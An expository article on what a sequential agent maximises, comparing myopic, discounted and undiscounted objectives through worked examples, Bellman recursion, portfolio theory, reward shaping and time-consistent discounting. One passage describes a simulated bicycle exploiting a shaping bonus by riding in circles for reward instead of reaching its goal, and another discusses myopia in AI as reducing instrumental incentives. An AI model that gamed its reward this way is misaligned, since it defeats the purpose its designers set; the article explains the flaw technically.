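# Immediate Utility, Discounted Utility or the Plain Sum: What a Sequential Agent Maximises

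## Three things a sequential agent could be maximising

A sequential agent makes a series of choices, each of which affects the situation in which it makes the next. Examples include a person managing a bank account, a rat pressing levers for food and a program playing chess. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often model such an agent as a maximiser. They assign a number, called utility, to what the agent gets, and assume that it picks whatever brings the highest number. Because utility arrives at different times, the modeller also has to decide how much later utility counts.

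A sequential agent could give future utility no weight and maximise only the utility of its next action. It could give future utility less weight the further off it is, which yields a discounted sum. Or it could give future utility the same weight as present utility, which yields a plain sum. These models can predict different behaviour in the same situation, and the plain sum sometimes has no finite value.

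### A single choice

Suppose an agent can take 3 units of utility for certain, or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o)

Here a is the action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent takes a, and u(o) is the utility of o. The gamble's expected utility is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so an agent that maximises expected utility takes the gamble.

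The agent will end up with nothing six times in ten, but that does not make the gamble a mistake. *Decision Theory FAQ*, an introductory guide, calls a decision right if its actual outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative, and rational if the agent has most reason to take it at the time. In its example, a Swedish attack on a Russian army succeeded, so the decision to attack was right, but it was irrational because the Swedes had no good reason to expect victory. An agent that takes the gamble and loses has made a rational decision that was not right. All three objectives for repeated choice concern rationality in this sense, since they score what the agent can expect when it chooses, not how things turn out.

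### What repetition adds

Suppose someone decides each night whether to brush their teeth. Skipping is slightly more pleasant tonight, but it makes bad teeth next year a little more likely, and bad teeth will hurt no matter what the person does by then.

The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the condition of the teeth), a set of actions (brush or skip), a rule for the immediate utility of each action in each state, and a rule for the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the teeth got into their present condition.

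The agent contributes a policy, a rule for what it does in each situation. The modeller needs whole policies because a single night's choice has no definite long-run payoff on its own. The value of brushing tonight depends partly on whether the person will brush tomorrow.

An agent's immediate utility is the utility it gets from the current step alone. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error, call it reward. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing about how to compare long-run effects, calls the continuous-time counterpart "instantaneous utility", u(t), which is integrated over time rather than summed.

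### The three objectives

Write r₀ for immediate utility at the present step, r₁ for immediate utility one step later, and so on, and E for the expected value. The agent could then choose its policy so as to maximise any of these:

Immediate utility: E[r₀]

Discounted sum: E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …], with γ between 0 and 1

Plain sum: E[r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …]

The discount factor γ (gamma) is the weight of utility one step ahead relative to utility now. Utility two steps ahead gets the weight γ × γ, and utility k steps ahead gets γᵏ. If γ is 0, every term after the first vanishes and the discounted sum equals immediate utility, which makes the agent myopic. If γ is 1, every weight is 1 and the discounted sum equals the plain sum. Immediate utility and the plain sum are therefore special cases of discounted utility, and values of γ between 0 and 1 give intermediate degrees of patience.

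A discounted sum can also use weights that are not powers of a single number. *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, a note for non-specialists, starts from a more general sum in which consumption in 2008 counts in full and consumption in each later year has its own weight, f(2009), f(2010) and so on, all below 1. The formula with γ is the special case in which each weight is γ times the one before.

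Economists often state the same fact as a discount rate, ρ (rho), where γ = 1/(1 + ρ). A rate of 5% a year is a factor of about 0.952. The two are easy to mix up because a higher rate means a lower factor. No discounting is a rate of 0 but a factor of 1, and a rate of 1 (that is, 100%) is a factor of 0.5. No finite rate produces a fully myopic agent. Either number also means little without the length of the step. If the step is a day, even a factor of 0.99 leaves utility a year away with under 3% of its weight.

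The same three options came up in an online argument over whether an ideal agent would discount at all. The participant who listed them thought that only immediate and discounted utility make mathematical sense, and that immediate utility makes no sense as a model of human motivation. Another participant, who thought that practical agents discount mainly because their resources are limited, agreed that immediate utility is a poor model, since it describes someone who eats chocolate cake all day and never brushes their teeth. A third pointed out that the discounted sum includes the other two as special cases, with the "discount rate" set to 0 or 1. This is correct if "discount rate" means the discount factor. A literal discount rate of 0 gives the plain sum, but a rate of 1 halves the weight at every step.

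The verdict on the plain sum is too sweeping. Over a finite number of steps, the sum of finite utilities is finite. It can also be finite over an endless future if the utilities shrink fast enough. For example, 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to 2. The sum is not finite when utility continues for ever at a steady nonzero level, and it is disputed whether another rule can replace it in that case. The cake and toothbrush examples make a good first case against myopia, but they assume that the person gets no satisfaction tonight from the prospect of healthy teeth.

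### A worked example

Suppose an agent chooses once, with no uncertainty, between two options. Option A gives 3 units of utility now and none afterwards, while option B gives none now and 1 at every later step.

The myopic agent compares 3 with 0 and takes A. It would still take A if B yielded a million at every later step. It may foresee all the later utilities perfectly and still give them no weight.

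For a discounter with an endless future, A is worth 3 and B is worth

γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1 − γ)

B wins when γ/(1 − γ) is greater than 3, which rearranges to γ greater than 0.75.

| Discount factor γ | Discount rate ρ | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no finite rate | 3 | 0 | A |
| 0.5 | 100% | 3 | 1 | A |
| 0.75 | 33.3% | 3 | 3 | tie |
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 3 | 9 | B |
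| 0.99 | 1.0% | 3 | 99 | B |
| 1 | 0% | 3 | no finite value | no comparison of finite totals |

The plain sum needs a last step. If N steps remain after the present one, B is worth N, so the agent takes B when N is more than 3 and is indifferent when N is exactly 3. With no last step, B's running total grows without limit, and it seems fair to say that B beats A. But suppose a third option, C, pays 2 at every later step. C is better than B at every step but the first, where they are equal, yet the plain sum assigns infinity to both, so an agent that went by the totals alone would have no reason to prefer C.

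The plain sum, in the last row of the table, differs in kind from the discounted sum in the row above it. If γ is below 1 and no single step can bring more than some maximum M, the discounted total can never exceed M/(1 − γ), however long the future. That bound rises without limit as γ approaches 1. The plain sum is the same formula with γ = 1, but over an endless future it lacks the bound that makes the formula usable for smaller γ.

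The quantity 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, also roughly measures how far ahead a discounting agent looks. It is 10 steps at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99. At the threshold of 0.75 it is 4 steps, including the present one, which is also the number of steps at which an agent maximising the plain sum is indifferent between A and B. If a payoff stays constant from the present step on, a discounting agent with an endless future values it exactly as much as an agent maximising the plain sum over 1/(1 − γ) steps would.

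For other streams, the two methods disagree. Suppose option D yields 100 on the twentieth step from now and nothing on any other step. A planner who adds up only the next ten steps ignores that reward and values D at 0. A discounter with a factor of 0.9 also has an effective horizon of ten steps, but values D at 100 × 0.9²⁰, or about 12, and prefers it to A.

An agent can both discount future payments and have a finite future. With a discount factor of 0.8 and an endless future, B is worth 4 and the agent takes it. If the future ends after 6 more steps, B is worth about 2.95 and the agent takes A. With a seventh step, B is worth about 3.16 and the agent takes B again. An observer who saw the agent take A could not tell from that choice alone whether it was impatient or expected the payments to stop.

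### Highest score now, or highest utility now

The participant who brought up the cake was also puzzled that the three options seem to leave out an agent that works out a utility for each available action and picks the action with the highest utility. This looks like the first option, since the agent is maximising something about its next action, but the first option rules out looking ahead, and real agents do look ahead.

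The puzzle comes from using "utility of an action" for two quantities. One is immediate utility, which is what the action brings at this step. The other is the action's value, which is the expected sum of present and later utility, weighted by the discount factor. Every maximiser picks the action with the highest score at the moment of choice, but agents differ in what goes into the score.

In a Markov decision process the relation between the two quantities is short enough to write down:

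Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, r(s, a) is the immediate utility, s′ is the state that follows, and V(s′) is the value of being in that state if the agent then acts as well as it can by its own standard. All later consequences enter through V(s′), so an agent with a good estimate of V for the states it could reach next doesn't have to trace the whole future at each step.

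Choosing B leads to a state that gives a utility of 1 at every step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the value of that state is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. So Q for B is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, while Q for A is 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3. The agent therefore chooses B, even though B gives no immediate utility. If γ is 0, the last term drops out and value equals immediate utility, so the agent chooses A, which has a Q of 3 compared with 0 for B.

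The statement "It always does what seems best at the moment" is therefore true of both the most far-sighted maximiser and the most short-sighted, because it describes how a maximiser chooses without specifying what it maximises.

### Utility for whole histories and utility for steps

All of this assumes that the agent receives utility step by step. Often it is more natural to assign a single number to the whole sequence of events. A chess player who cares only about winning gives 1 to a game that ends in a win and 0 to one that ends in a loss, so a win in 50 moves is as good as a win in 5.

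A chess player who cares only about winning can be described step by step with a reward of 1 for the winning move and 0 for every other move, but then the choice of objective matters. The plain sum reproduces the player's preferences, since every won game totals 1. A player with a discount factor of 0.99 values a win 5 moves away at about 0.95 and a win 50 moves away at about 0.61, so it will accept some extra risk of losing in order to win sooner. A myopic player is indifferent between all moves until it can checkmate immediately.

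*Utility versus Reward function* works out how far reward functions and utility functions are interchangeable. It defines a reward function as one that assigns a number to each history of actions and observations so far, and a utility function as one that assigns a number to each complete world, which includes the agent's full history. An agent receives reward along the way, but it doesn't receive utility in that sense; it only makes some worlds more probable than others.

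If the number of steps is finite and known, the two forms are equivalent. To turn rewards into a utility, one adds up the rewards along each history and assigns the total to every world that contains that history. To turn a utility into rewards, one fixes any policy as a reference, calculates the expected utility of following it from each point, and gives the agent a reward at each step equal to the change in that expectation. These rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial expectation, which the agent cannot affect, so both agents choose the same policies. Neither conversion is unique. One can add a bonus at one step and subtract it at a later one without changing any choice.

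A commenter on the post raised a harder case, in which one world is better than another but the only way to get from the worse to the better is to kill everyone and replace them with happier people. If utility depended only on the final state, it would be higher after this move. The answer in the thread was that utility can depend on the entire history of states, so a good ending can get lower utility because of how it came about.

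If there is no last step, the equivalence holds in only one direction. Every bounded, discounted reward function still has a matching bounded utility function, but according to the post, some bounded utility functions have no matching reward function. Its example is in effect an agent with a button, whose utility is 1 if it never presses the button and 0 otherwise. If the reference policy is certain to press the button eventually, the expected utility starts at 0 and never changes. Every reward is then 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer never pressing the button, which would give it a utility of 1.

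So a bad choice of reference policy can make the conversion fail even when a suitable reward function exists. One such function here penalises the agent the first time it presses, by enough to cancel the discount. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for a first press 50 steps from the start must be about 194 for its discounted weight to be 1, and the required penalty grows without limit the later the first press comes. This fits another of the post's results, that a matching reward function may be unbounded even when the utility is bounded.

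The general claim is still true, as a small change to the example shows. Suppose the utility is 1 if the agent presses the button infinitely often and 0 if it stops at some point, and suppose some scheme of step-by-step rewards has discounted totals that match this utility. If the agent left the button alone for long enough, its running total would fall below ⅓, because never pressing again leads to 0. If it then pressed at every step, the total would eventually rise above ⅔, because pressing forever leads to 1. An agent that alternated between these two phases forever, switching each time the total crossed the threshold, would press infinitely often, so its total should converge to 1. But the total would keep moving between below ⅓ and above ⅔ and never converge, so no such scheme exists, whatever the discount factor.

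## Theory: maximising only immediate utility

A myopic agent has a discount factor of 0, so it takes whichever action has the highest immediate utility r(s, a) in its current state. Computer scientists call this greedy choice. The agent has to apply the rule afresh at every step, because maximising E[r₀] from the start constrains only the first action and allows any later behaviour. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) likewise point out in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* that when an agent's horizon is cut to nothing, the objective covers only the states in which the agent starts, although the agent will meet others.

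### What the objective needs and what it ignores

The myopic objective is finite whenever the expected immediate utilities are finite, even if there are infinitely many steps. To maximise it, the agent needs only the expected immediate utility of each action. It does not need to know the transition probabilities, predict its own later choices or know how many steps remain.

Looking less far ahead can help when forecasts are poor. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, showed that when an agent must estimate its model of the world from data, planning with a shorter horizon than the true one can produce a better policy. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) cites several studies that used a fully myopic agent because they had so little data. Usually, though, poor forecasts justify only a shorter horizon, not ignoring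 the future entirely. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which deals with inferring an agent's rewards and discount factor from its behaviour, derives error bounds that suggest the best discount factor lies between 0 and the true one.

An agent that maximises only immediate utility doesn't need to forecast, but it is also indifferent among all futures. If two actions have equal immediate utility, its objective gives it no reason to prefer either, even if one leads to ruin. An agent with a discount factor only slightly above 0 would break such a tie by looking at the next step. A strictly myopic agent also has no reason to acquire anything useful only later, such as savings or tools. In a wiki entry on myopia in AI, Dakara and abramdemski list "reduced instrumental incentives" among its properties for this reason.

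### How much greedy choice can lose

In the earlier choice between 3 units now (option A) and 1 unit at every later step (option B), the myopic agent takes A. By the standard of a patient agent with discount factor γ, it loses γ/(1 − γ) − 3 units. This loss is 6 when γ = 0.9, 96 when γ = 0.99 and 996 when γ = 0.999, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

If the utility of each step lies between 0 and some maximum M, then for any fixed γ below 1 the greedy policy's total discounted loss is at most γM/(1 − γ). No policy beats it at the first step, and it can fall short by at most M at each later step. This bound can't be lowered much. Suppose A gives utility 0.001 now and nothing later, while B gives nothing now and M at every later step. The greedy policy chooses A, and its loss is within 0.001 of the bound.

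*Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025), a paper on training language models, gives a bound for a policy chosen with discount factor γ but judged by the plain sum over H steps, with rewards between −R and R. Write S for 1 + γ + … + γᴴ⁻¹, which rises from 1 to H as γ goes from 0 to 1, and D for the average mismatch between the policy and the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is then at most

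2R(H − S + S²D)

With γ = 0 this is 2R(H − 1 + D), which grows with every step added. The paper is wrong to conclude that some factor strictly between 0 and 1 makes the bound smallest just because one part falls as γ rises and the other grows. If D stays fixed, the bound is lowest at S = 1/(2D), so a mismatch of one half or more puts the minimum at γ = 0, and a mismatch of 1/(2H) or less puts it at γ = 1. The factor with the smallest bound also need not be the one with the smallest loss.

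A myopic agent can also end up worse off by its own measure, immediate utility. In an example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, an agent can press a button that gives +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. The myopic agent presses it every time, so from the second episode on it gets 1 − 10 = −9 per episode, while an agent that never pressed would get 0. Any agent with a discount factor above 0.1 would not press the button.

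### No value on information

Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers at each step. Researchers call this a bandit problem and the levers arms. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The risky arm gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns probability 0.4 to it always giving 1. One pull of the risky arm is enough for the agent to learn which it is.

The expected immediate utility of the risky arm is 0.4, so the myopic agent pulls the safe one. This gives it no information about the risky arm, so it faces the same comparison at every step and never tries the risky arm.

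An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 values the safe arm at 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If it tries the risky arm, it can stay with it in the good case and go back to the safe arm in the bad case, which is worth

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0 + 0.9 × 5) = 6.7

Trying the risky arm lowers immediate expected utility by 0.1. It then has a 0.4 probability of adding 0.5 at every later step, for an expected discounted gain of 0.2γ/(1 − γ). This gain exceeds the initial loss whenever γ is greater than 1/3.

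A patient agent would not prefer the risky arm if it had to commit to one arm for ever. At a discount factor of 0.9, the risky arm would then be worth 4 and the other arm 5, and no other factor would reverse the order. The additional 2.7 comes entirely from being able to switch back after a bad result.

A myopic agent can still learn from experience. If it gave the good case a probability of 0.6, it would try the risky arm immediately and return to the safe one after a payoff of 0. It would therefore discover that it had been too optimistic, but an agent that is too pessimistic may never find out. In the original example, there is a 40% chance that the agent misses out on half a unit at every step for ever.

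A myopic agent would also give up some utility for information it could use at once. Learning the risky arm's type before the current pull would raise its expected immediate utility from 0.5 to 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the information would be worth up to 0.2. If asking took a separate step, the information would be worth nothing to the agent. Whether a myopic agent gathers information before acting therefore depends partly on how the modeller divides the process into steps.

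### When actions do not affect later states

In some problems, the greedy choice is also the best choice over the long run. The simplest is the contextual bandit, in which the agent sees a situation, acts, receives a payoff and then faces a new situation that does not depend on what it did. A website that picks a headline for each new visitor is roughly in this position. In a contextual bandit, the last term of Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] is the same for every action, so the discount factor does not affect which action is best.

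The two-armed example seems to contradict this because pulling an arm changes neither arm but does change what the agent knows, which affects how well it can do later. The result therefore requires the agent to know the expected payoffs already, or at least to learn equally much whatever it does.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) is an apparent counterexample. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The paper treats it as a contextual bandit and argues that greedy sampling learns efficiently. But the objective penalises departures from a reference policy, and the best policy under such a penalty gives some probability to every answer the reference policy might produce. If the agent with the two arms had a reference policy of pulling each half the time, and a penalty of suitable form with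 a weight of 0.1, it would pull the risky arm about 27% of the time even though it expected less from that arm. It would soon discover the arm's type without valuing the discovery.

Greedy choice can also be optimal when actions affect the future, provided that the actions with the highest immediate utility also lead to the best position later. In *Global and Approximate Global Optimality of Myopic Economic Decisions*, Tesfatsion (1980) shows that this holds if the best expected return in the next period is an increasing linear function of the return achieved in this one. Where this condition fails, she bounds the loss from greedy choice. The bound grows with uncertainty and shrinks as the positive correlation between present and future returns strengthens. She expects greedy choice to do well in production and investment, where a good period tends to leave more to work with in the next,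 and worse in consumption, where using more now often means having less later.

### An investor with logarithmic utility

The best-known case from economics is an investor who cares only about the logarithm of their wealth at a final date. Suppose they neither add nor withdraw money, pay no trading costs and are too small to move prices. Final wealth is then initial wealth multiplied by each period's return factor, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

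log W_T = log W₀ + log R₁ + log R₂ + … + log R_T

Each portfolio choice affects only its own term, so the investor maximises the expected total by maximising the expected logarithm of return in each period separately. For example, someone who can repeatedly bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time should stake 20% of their wealth on heads each round, however many rounds remain.

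*Optimal multiperiod portfolio policies* (Mossin, 1968) studied which utility functions let an investor ignore later periods in this way. *Investing for the Short and the Long Term* lists Samuelson (1969) and Hakansson (1970) among the other early work on the question. When returns in different periods are independent, both the logarithm and power functions of wealth qualify. *The Myopic Property in Decision Models* proves that only the logarithm qualifies when one period's return helps predict the next.

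An example with two periods shows why. In the first period, the economy is good or bad with equal probability. After a good period the investor can triple their money in the second, and after a bad one they can only keep it. In the first period they choose between cash and a share that multiplies money by 1.7 in a good economy and by 0.1 in a bad one. The share's average factor is 0.9, so an investor who cares about expected wealth would choose cash if the first period were the only one. Over both periods, cash gives an average of ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 per unit invested, while the share gives ½ × 1.7 × 3 + ½ × 0.1 × 1 = 2.6. The far-sighted investor buys the share because it pays off when money can grow most in the next period. For the logarithmic investor, the tripling adds log 3 after a good period whichever asset they held, so it doesn't affect the first choice and they keep cash.

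*Optimal Portfolio Decision Making Where the Horizon is Infinite* extends the result to an investor who has no final date and whose utility depends only on the tail of the sequence of wealth, so the wealth levels in any finite number of periods do not affect it. Maximising the expected logarithm each period is still optimal.

These investors follow a one-period rule, but they aren't myopic in the sense of γ = 0, because all of their utility lies at the final date or beyond. An agent that gave no weight to later utility would be indifferent among portfolios until the last period. The rule works because the logarithm of current wealth measures how good the future will be, up to an amount that the investor can't influence.

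### Building foresight into the reward

A modeller can create that situation deliberately by changing the rewards. Trainers of learning programs often do this, which is called reward shaping, because a program learns slowly if its only reward is far ahead. Careless shaping can change which behaviour is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 per move and gets 100 at a goal. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward earns 3 − 1 = 2 and a move back loses 1, so it can gain 1 per round trip forever without reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had reported in 1998 that a simulated bicycle with a similar bonus rode in circles around its starting point.

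Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add to each step's reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next state. The bicycle now has to give back, when it retreats, what it gained by advancing. Over a whole history, the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs, since each step adds a potential that the next step subtracts. With γ below 1, an endless future and bounded potentials, all that remains is −Φ(s₀), as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out. The agent can't affect its starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount and the best policies stay the best. Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse: apart from rescaling the rewards, any other change can make a bad policy optimal in some decision process.

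Now let the potential of each state be V*(s), its value to an agent with discount factor γ and the original reward. The expected shaped reward of an action is

r(s, a) + γ · E[V*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

where Q*(s, a) is the action's value to that same agent. Since V*(s) is the highest Q* available in the state, the shaped reward is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, take this to be the ideal form of shaping, because each mistake brings its penalty at once. An agent that maximises only its immediate shaped reward therefore makes the same choices as a perfectly far-sighted agent with the original reward.

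In the choice between A and B with a factor of 0.9, the starting state is worth 9, the state after A is worth 0 and the state after B is worth 10. The shaped reward of A is 3 + 0 − 9 = −6, and that of B is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. The myopic agent now takes B. The penalty on A equals the loss the myopic agent incurred by taking A without shaping.

Shaping can also make a myopic agent seek information, if the state includes what the agent knows. At the start of the two-armed problem, V* is 6.7. The safe arm's shaped reward is 0.5 + 0.9 × 6.7 − 6.7 = −0.17, and the risky arm's is 0. The myopic agent therefore tries the risky arm immediately, which looks like curiosity to an observer.

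*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general version. If the best available reward is 0 in every state, greedy choice is optimal, because no sequence of rewards can total more than 0 and the greedy agent always gets 0. The discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are best. The paper applies this result to chatbots, whose developers often treat each reply as a separate bandit problem during training. If raters judge how far each reply falls short of the best available one, the learned reward already accounts for some of the reply's later effects.

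Tesfatsion had described much the same device in 1980, in a footnote and without discounting. She added an estimate of future returns to each period's return, subtracted it in the next period, and noted that a greedy policy that was optimal for the altered returns would also be optimal for the original ones. The logarithmic investor also fits this pattern, because with the logarithm of wealth as the potential and no discounting, the shaped reward for each period is the logarithm of that period's return.

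All this requires working out V* first, and an estimate may be wrong. If the potential is off by at most ε in any state, a greedy agent loses at most 2γε in value with each choice, and at most 2γε/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the total loss could be as much as 198. An error that is the same in every state does no harm, because only differences between the potentials affect the choice. Cheng and his co-authors illustrate this with a row of ten cells in which the best policy always moves right. They tested a planner that used half the true discount factor. It found the best policy when guided by the value function of an agent that moves at random. It failed when guided by the value function of a short-sighted agent, even though that agent did better than the random one from the starting cell. The random agent's values were low, but they followed the same trend as the optimal ones.

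### Inferring the objective from behaviour

Far-sighted behaviour alone therefore does not show that an agent has a far-sighted objective. A patient agent with the original reward and a myopic agent with the shaped reward agree on which actions are best in every state. If natural selection had shaped an animal's drives in this way, the animal might store food for the winter without giving the winter any weight. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that for any sequence of actions, some myopic utility function fits it, such as one that assigns 1 to each action the agent takes and 0 to the rest. Such a function explains nothing and predicts nothing new. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues which changes to a reward function would leave a given kind of data unaltered.

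A myopic agent might also act far-sightedly because of how it reasons about its own past. In the button example, suppose the agent is sure that its predecessor in the previous episode reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, it can infer that its predecessor pressed too, so it expects 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it expects 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence in this way will not press, even though it cares only about the current episode. It would press if it considered only what its choice causes, because its predecessor has already acted.

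The shaped agent and the patient one can choose differently after the world changes, because V* depends on what follows each action and the shaped rewards were computed from the old V*. Suppose B now gives its reward only once, at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, B is worth 0.9, and a patient agent that knows of the change switches to A. The myopic agent with the old shaped rewards still compares −6 with 0 and takes B. This test can't distinguish the two if the patient agent hasn't noticed the change, because it would then take B as well.

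## Theory: maximising a discounted sum

To build foresight into a myopic agent's rewards, a modeller first needs V*, the value of each state to an agent that discounts. If rewards are bounded, V* exists and the modeller can calculate it, because the weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to a finite total and each is the same fraction of the one before. This constant fraction also means that the discounting agent never drops a plan merely because time has passed.

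### Why the total is finite

If the reward at every step lies between −R and R, the discounted sum lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ), whereas the plain sum has no such bound. This holds because the first n weights add up to (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), which approaches 1/(1 − γ) as n grows. If R is 5 and γ is 0.9, every policy's value lies between −50 and 50, however long the agent lives.

Everything from step n onward is worth at most γⁿR/(1 − γ), which also shrinks towards 0 as n grows. At a discount factor of 0.9, the 10 steps of the effective horizon carry 65% of the total weight, and the first 44 steps carry 99%. The share beyond the effective horizon, here 35%, approaches 37% as γ approaches 1.

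Values are very sensitive to γ when γ is close to 1. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by over 10%. For a reward of 1 per step, the value rises from 100 to about 111.

When the discount factor is below 1, bounded rewards guarantee a finite total, but rewards that grow without bound can also have a finite total if they grow slowly enough. If the reward starts at 1 and grows by 5% a step, and the discount factor is 0.9, each discounted reward is 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times the previous one, and the total is about 18. If the reward grows by 12% a step instead, the multiplier is 1.008 and the total is infinite.

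### The Bellman recursion

A discounted sum contains a smaller copy of itself, since r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + …). The formula for an action's value, Q(s, a), already relies on this. A state is worth as much as the best action available in it, so

V(s) = max over a of { r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)] }

This is the Bellman recursion, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Pitis notes that Bellman's 1957 study of Markov decision processes arose from a problem about replacing equipment. A small replacement problem shows how the recursion works.

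Suppose a new machine earns 10 per step and has an even chance of being worn by the next step. A worn machine earns 4 per step and stays worn, unless its owner gives up one step's earnings to replace it. If the owner has a discount factor of 0.9 and replaces every worn machine at once, then

V(new) = 10 + 0.9 × [½V(new) + ½V(worn)]

V(worn) = 0 + 0.9 × V(new)

The solution is about 69.0 for a new machine and 62.1 for a worn one. Keeping the worn machine for one more step and then replacing it would be worth 4 + 0.9 × 62.1 = 59.9, so the owner does better to replace it immediately. A myopic owner would compare only the immediate rewards, 4 for keeping and 0 for replacing, and would keep the worn machine for ever. The two choices tie at a discount factor of exactly 0.5.

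When there are thousands of states, a program can solve the equations by starting with any guess at the values, putting it into the right-hand side, and using the result as its next guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the results differ by at most γd. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so when γ is less than 1, the guesses converge on the only bounded solution. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds remove at least 99% of the initial error. When γ is 1, the bound no longer guarantees that the error shrinks.

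### Plans that survive the passing of time

Suppose two agents can each choose between 10 units of utility on day 10 and 15 units on day 11. The first weights utility t days away by 1/(1 + t), a simple form of hyperbolic discounting. The second weights it by 0.7ᵗ, which is exponential (or geometric) discounting with γ = 0.7.

| Weight at t days | Day of choice | Value of 10 on day 10 | Value of 15 on day 11 | Preferred |
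|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + t) | day 0 | 0.91 | 1.25 | 15 |
| 1/(1 + t) | day 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 0.7ᵗ | day 0 | 0.282 | 0.297 | 15 |
| 0.7ᵗ | day 10 | 10 | 10.5 | 15 |

The hyperbolic agent plans to wait for the 15, is indifferent on day 9, and takes the 10 on day 10, although it has learned nothing new. On day 0 it gives day 11 a weight that is 11/12 of day 10's weight, but by day 10 that fraction has fallen to 1/2. For the exponential agent the fraction is 0.7 on every day, so the 15 is always worth 1.05 times as much as the 10.

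A time-consistent agent can still be impatient. An exponential agent with a discount factor of 0.6 values the 15 at 0.9 times the 10, so it always prefers the 10 and never waits for the 15.

In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz asked when someone who keeps reconsidering a plan will go on confirming it. Economists usually summarise his answer as an equivalence between time consistency and exponential discounting, as the philosopher Callender recounts in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) add a condition missing from that summary, which is that the discount weights must depend only on how far away a reward is. They call such weights "sliding" because the agent carries the same schedule forward as it ages.

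Lattimore and Hutter drop that condition and let the agent use a different list of weights at each age. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if each later list is proportional to the first over the steps still to come. Proportional lists give the same plans because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes no choice. If the lists are not proportional, the relative weight of some pair of future dates changes as the agent ages. The agent's preference between a reward on one of those dates and a reward of a suitable size on the other would then switch.

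Strotz's result has a short proof. Let D(k) be the weight of utility k steps away, with D(0) = 1. The agent initially gives future dates the weights D(1), D(2), D(3) and so on. One step later, it gives those same dates the weights D(0), D(1), D(2) and so on. Consistency requires the two lists to be proportional, so there is a number γ such that D(k+1) = γD(k) for every k, and therefore D(k) = γᵏ.

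If the weights do not shift forward as time passes, many schedules besides the exponential one are consistent. For example, an agent that counts every reward up to a fixed date equally and ignores all later rewards never changes its plans, but it needs to know the date in advance.

A window that moves forward with the agent can have much worse effects. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a reward only once, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. An agent that gives full weight to the current step and the next, and none to later steps, always prefers to wait one more step for the slightly larger reward, so it never collects anything. An exponential agent with a discount factor of 0.9 collects 3/4 at the third step, because the larger reward at the fourth would not make up for the extra discounting. Lattimore and Hutter observe that game-playing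 programs often search to a fixed depth and so have a moving window. They note that this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely in practice, and suggest that few games have rewards arranged in this way.

Small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors in an exponential schedule, do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that, for rewards between 0 and 1, an agent whose weights change with age loses at most twice the total change in the weights from each age to the next, plus an arbitrarily small remainder for the far future. The loss is measured by the agent's original weights.

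An agent that knows its weights will change can also plan around its later selves. Lattimore and Hutter treat the selves as players in a game and work backwards. In one example, the first self can take 4 now, or take 1 now and leave the next choice to the second self. The second self can then take 3 immediately, or 1 immediately and 3 a step later. The first self weights the three steps 2, 1 and 2, so it values taking the 4 at 8 and the other two streams at 5 and 9. It prefers the last stream, but the second self weights its own two steps 3 and 1, values its options at 9 and 6, and will take the 3. The first self therefore takes the 4.

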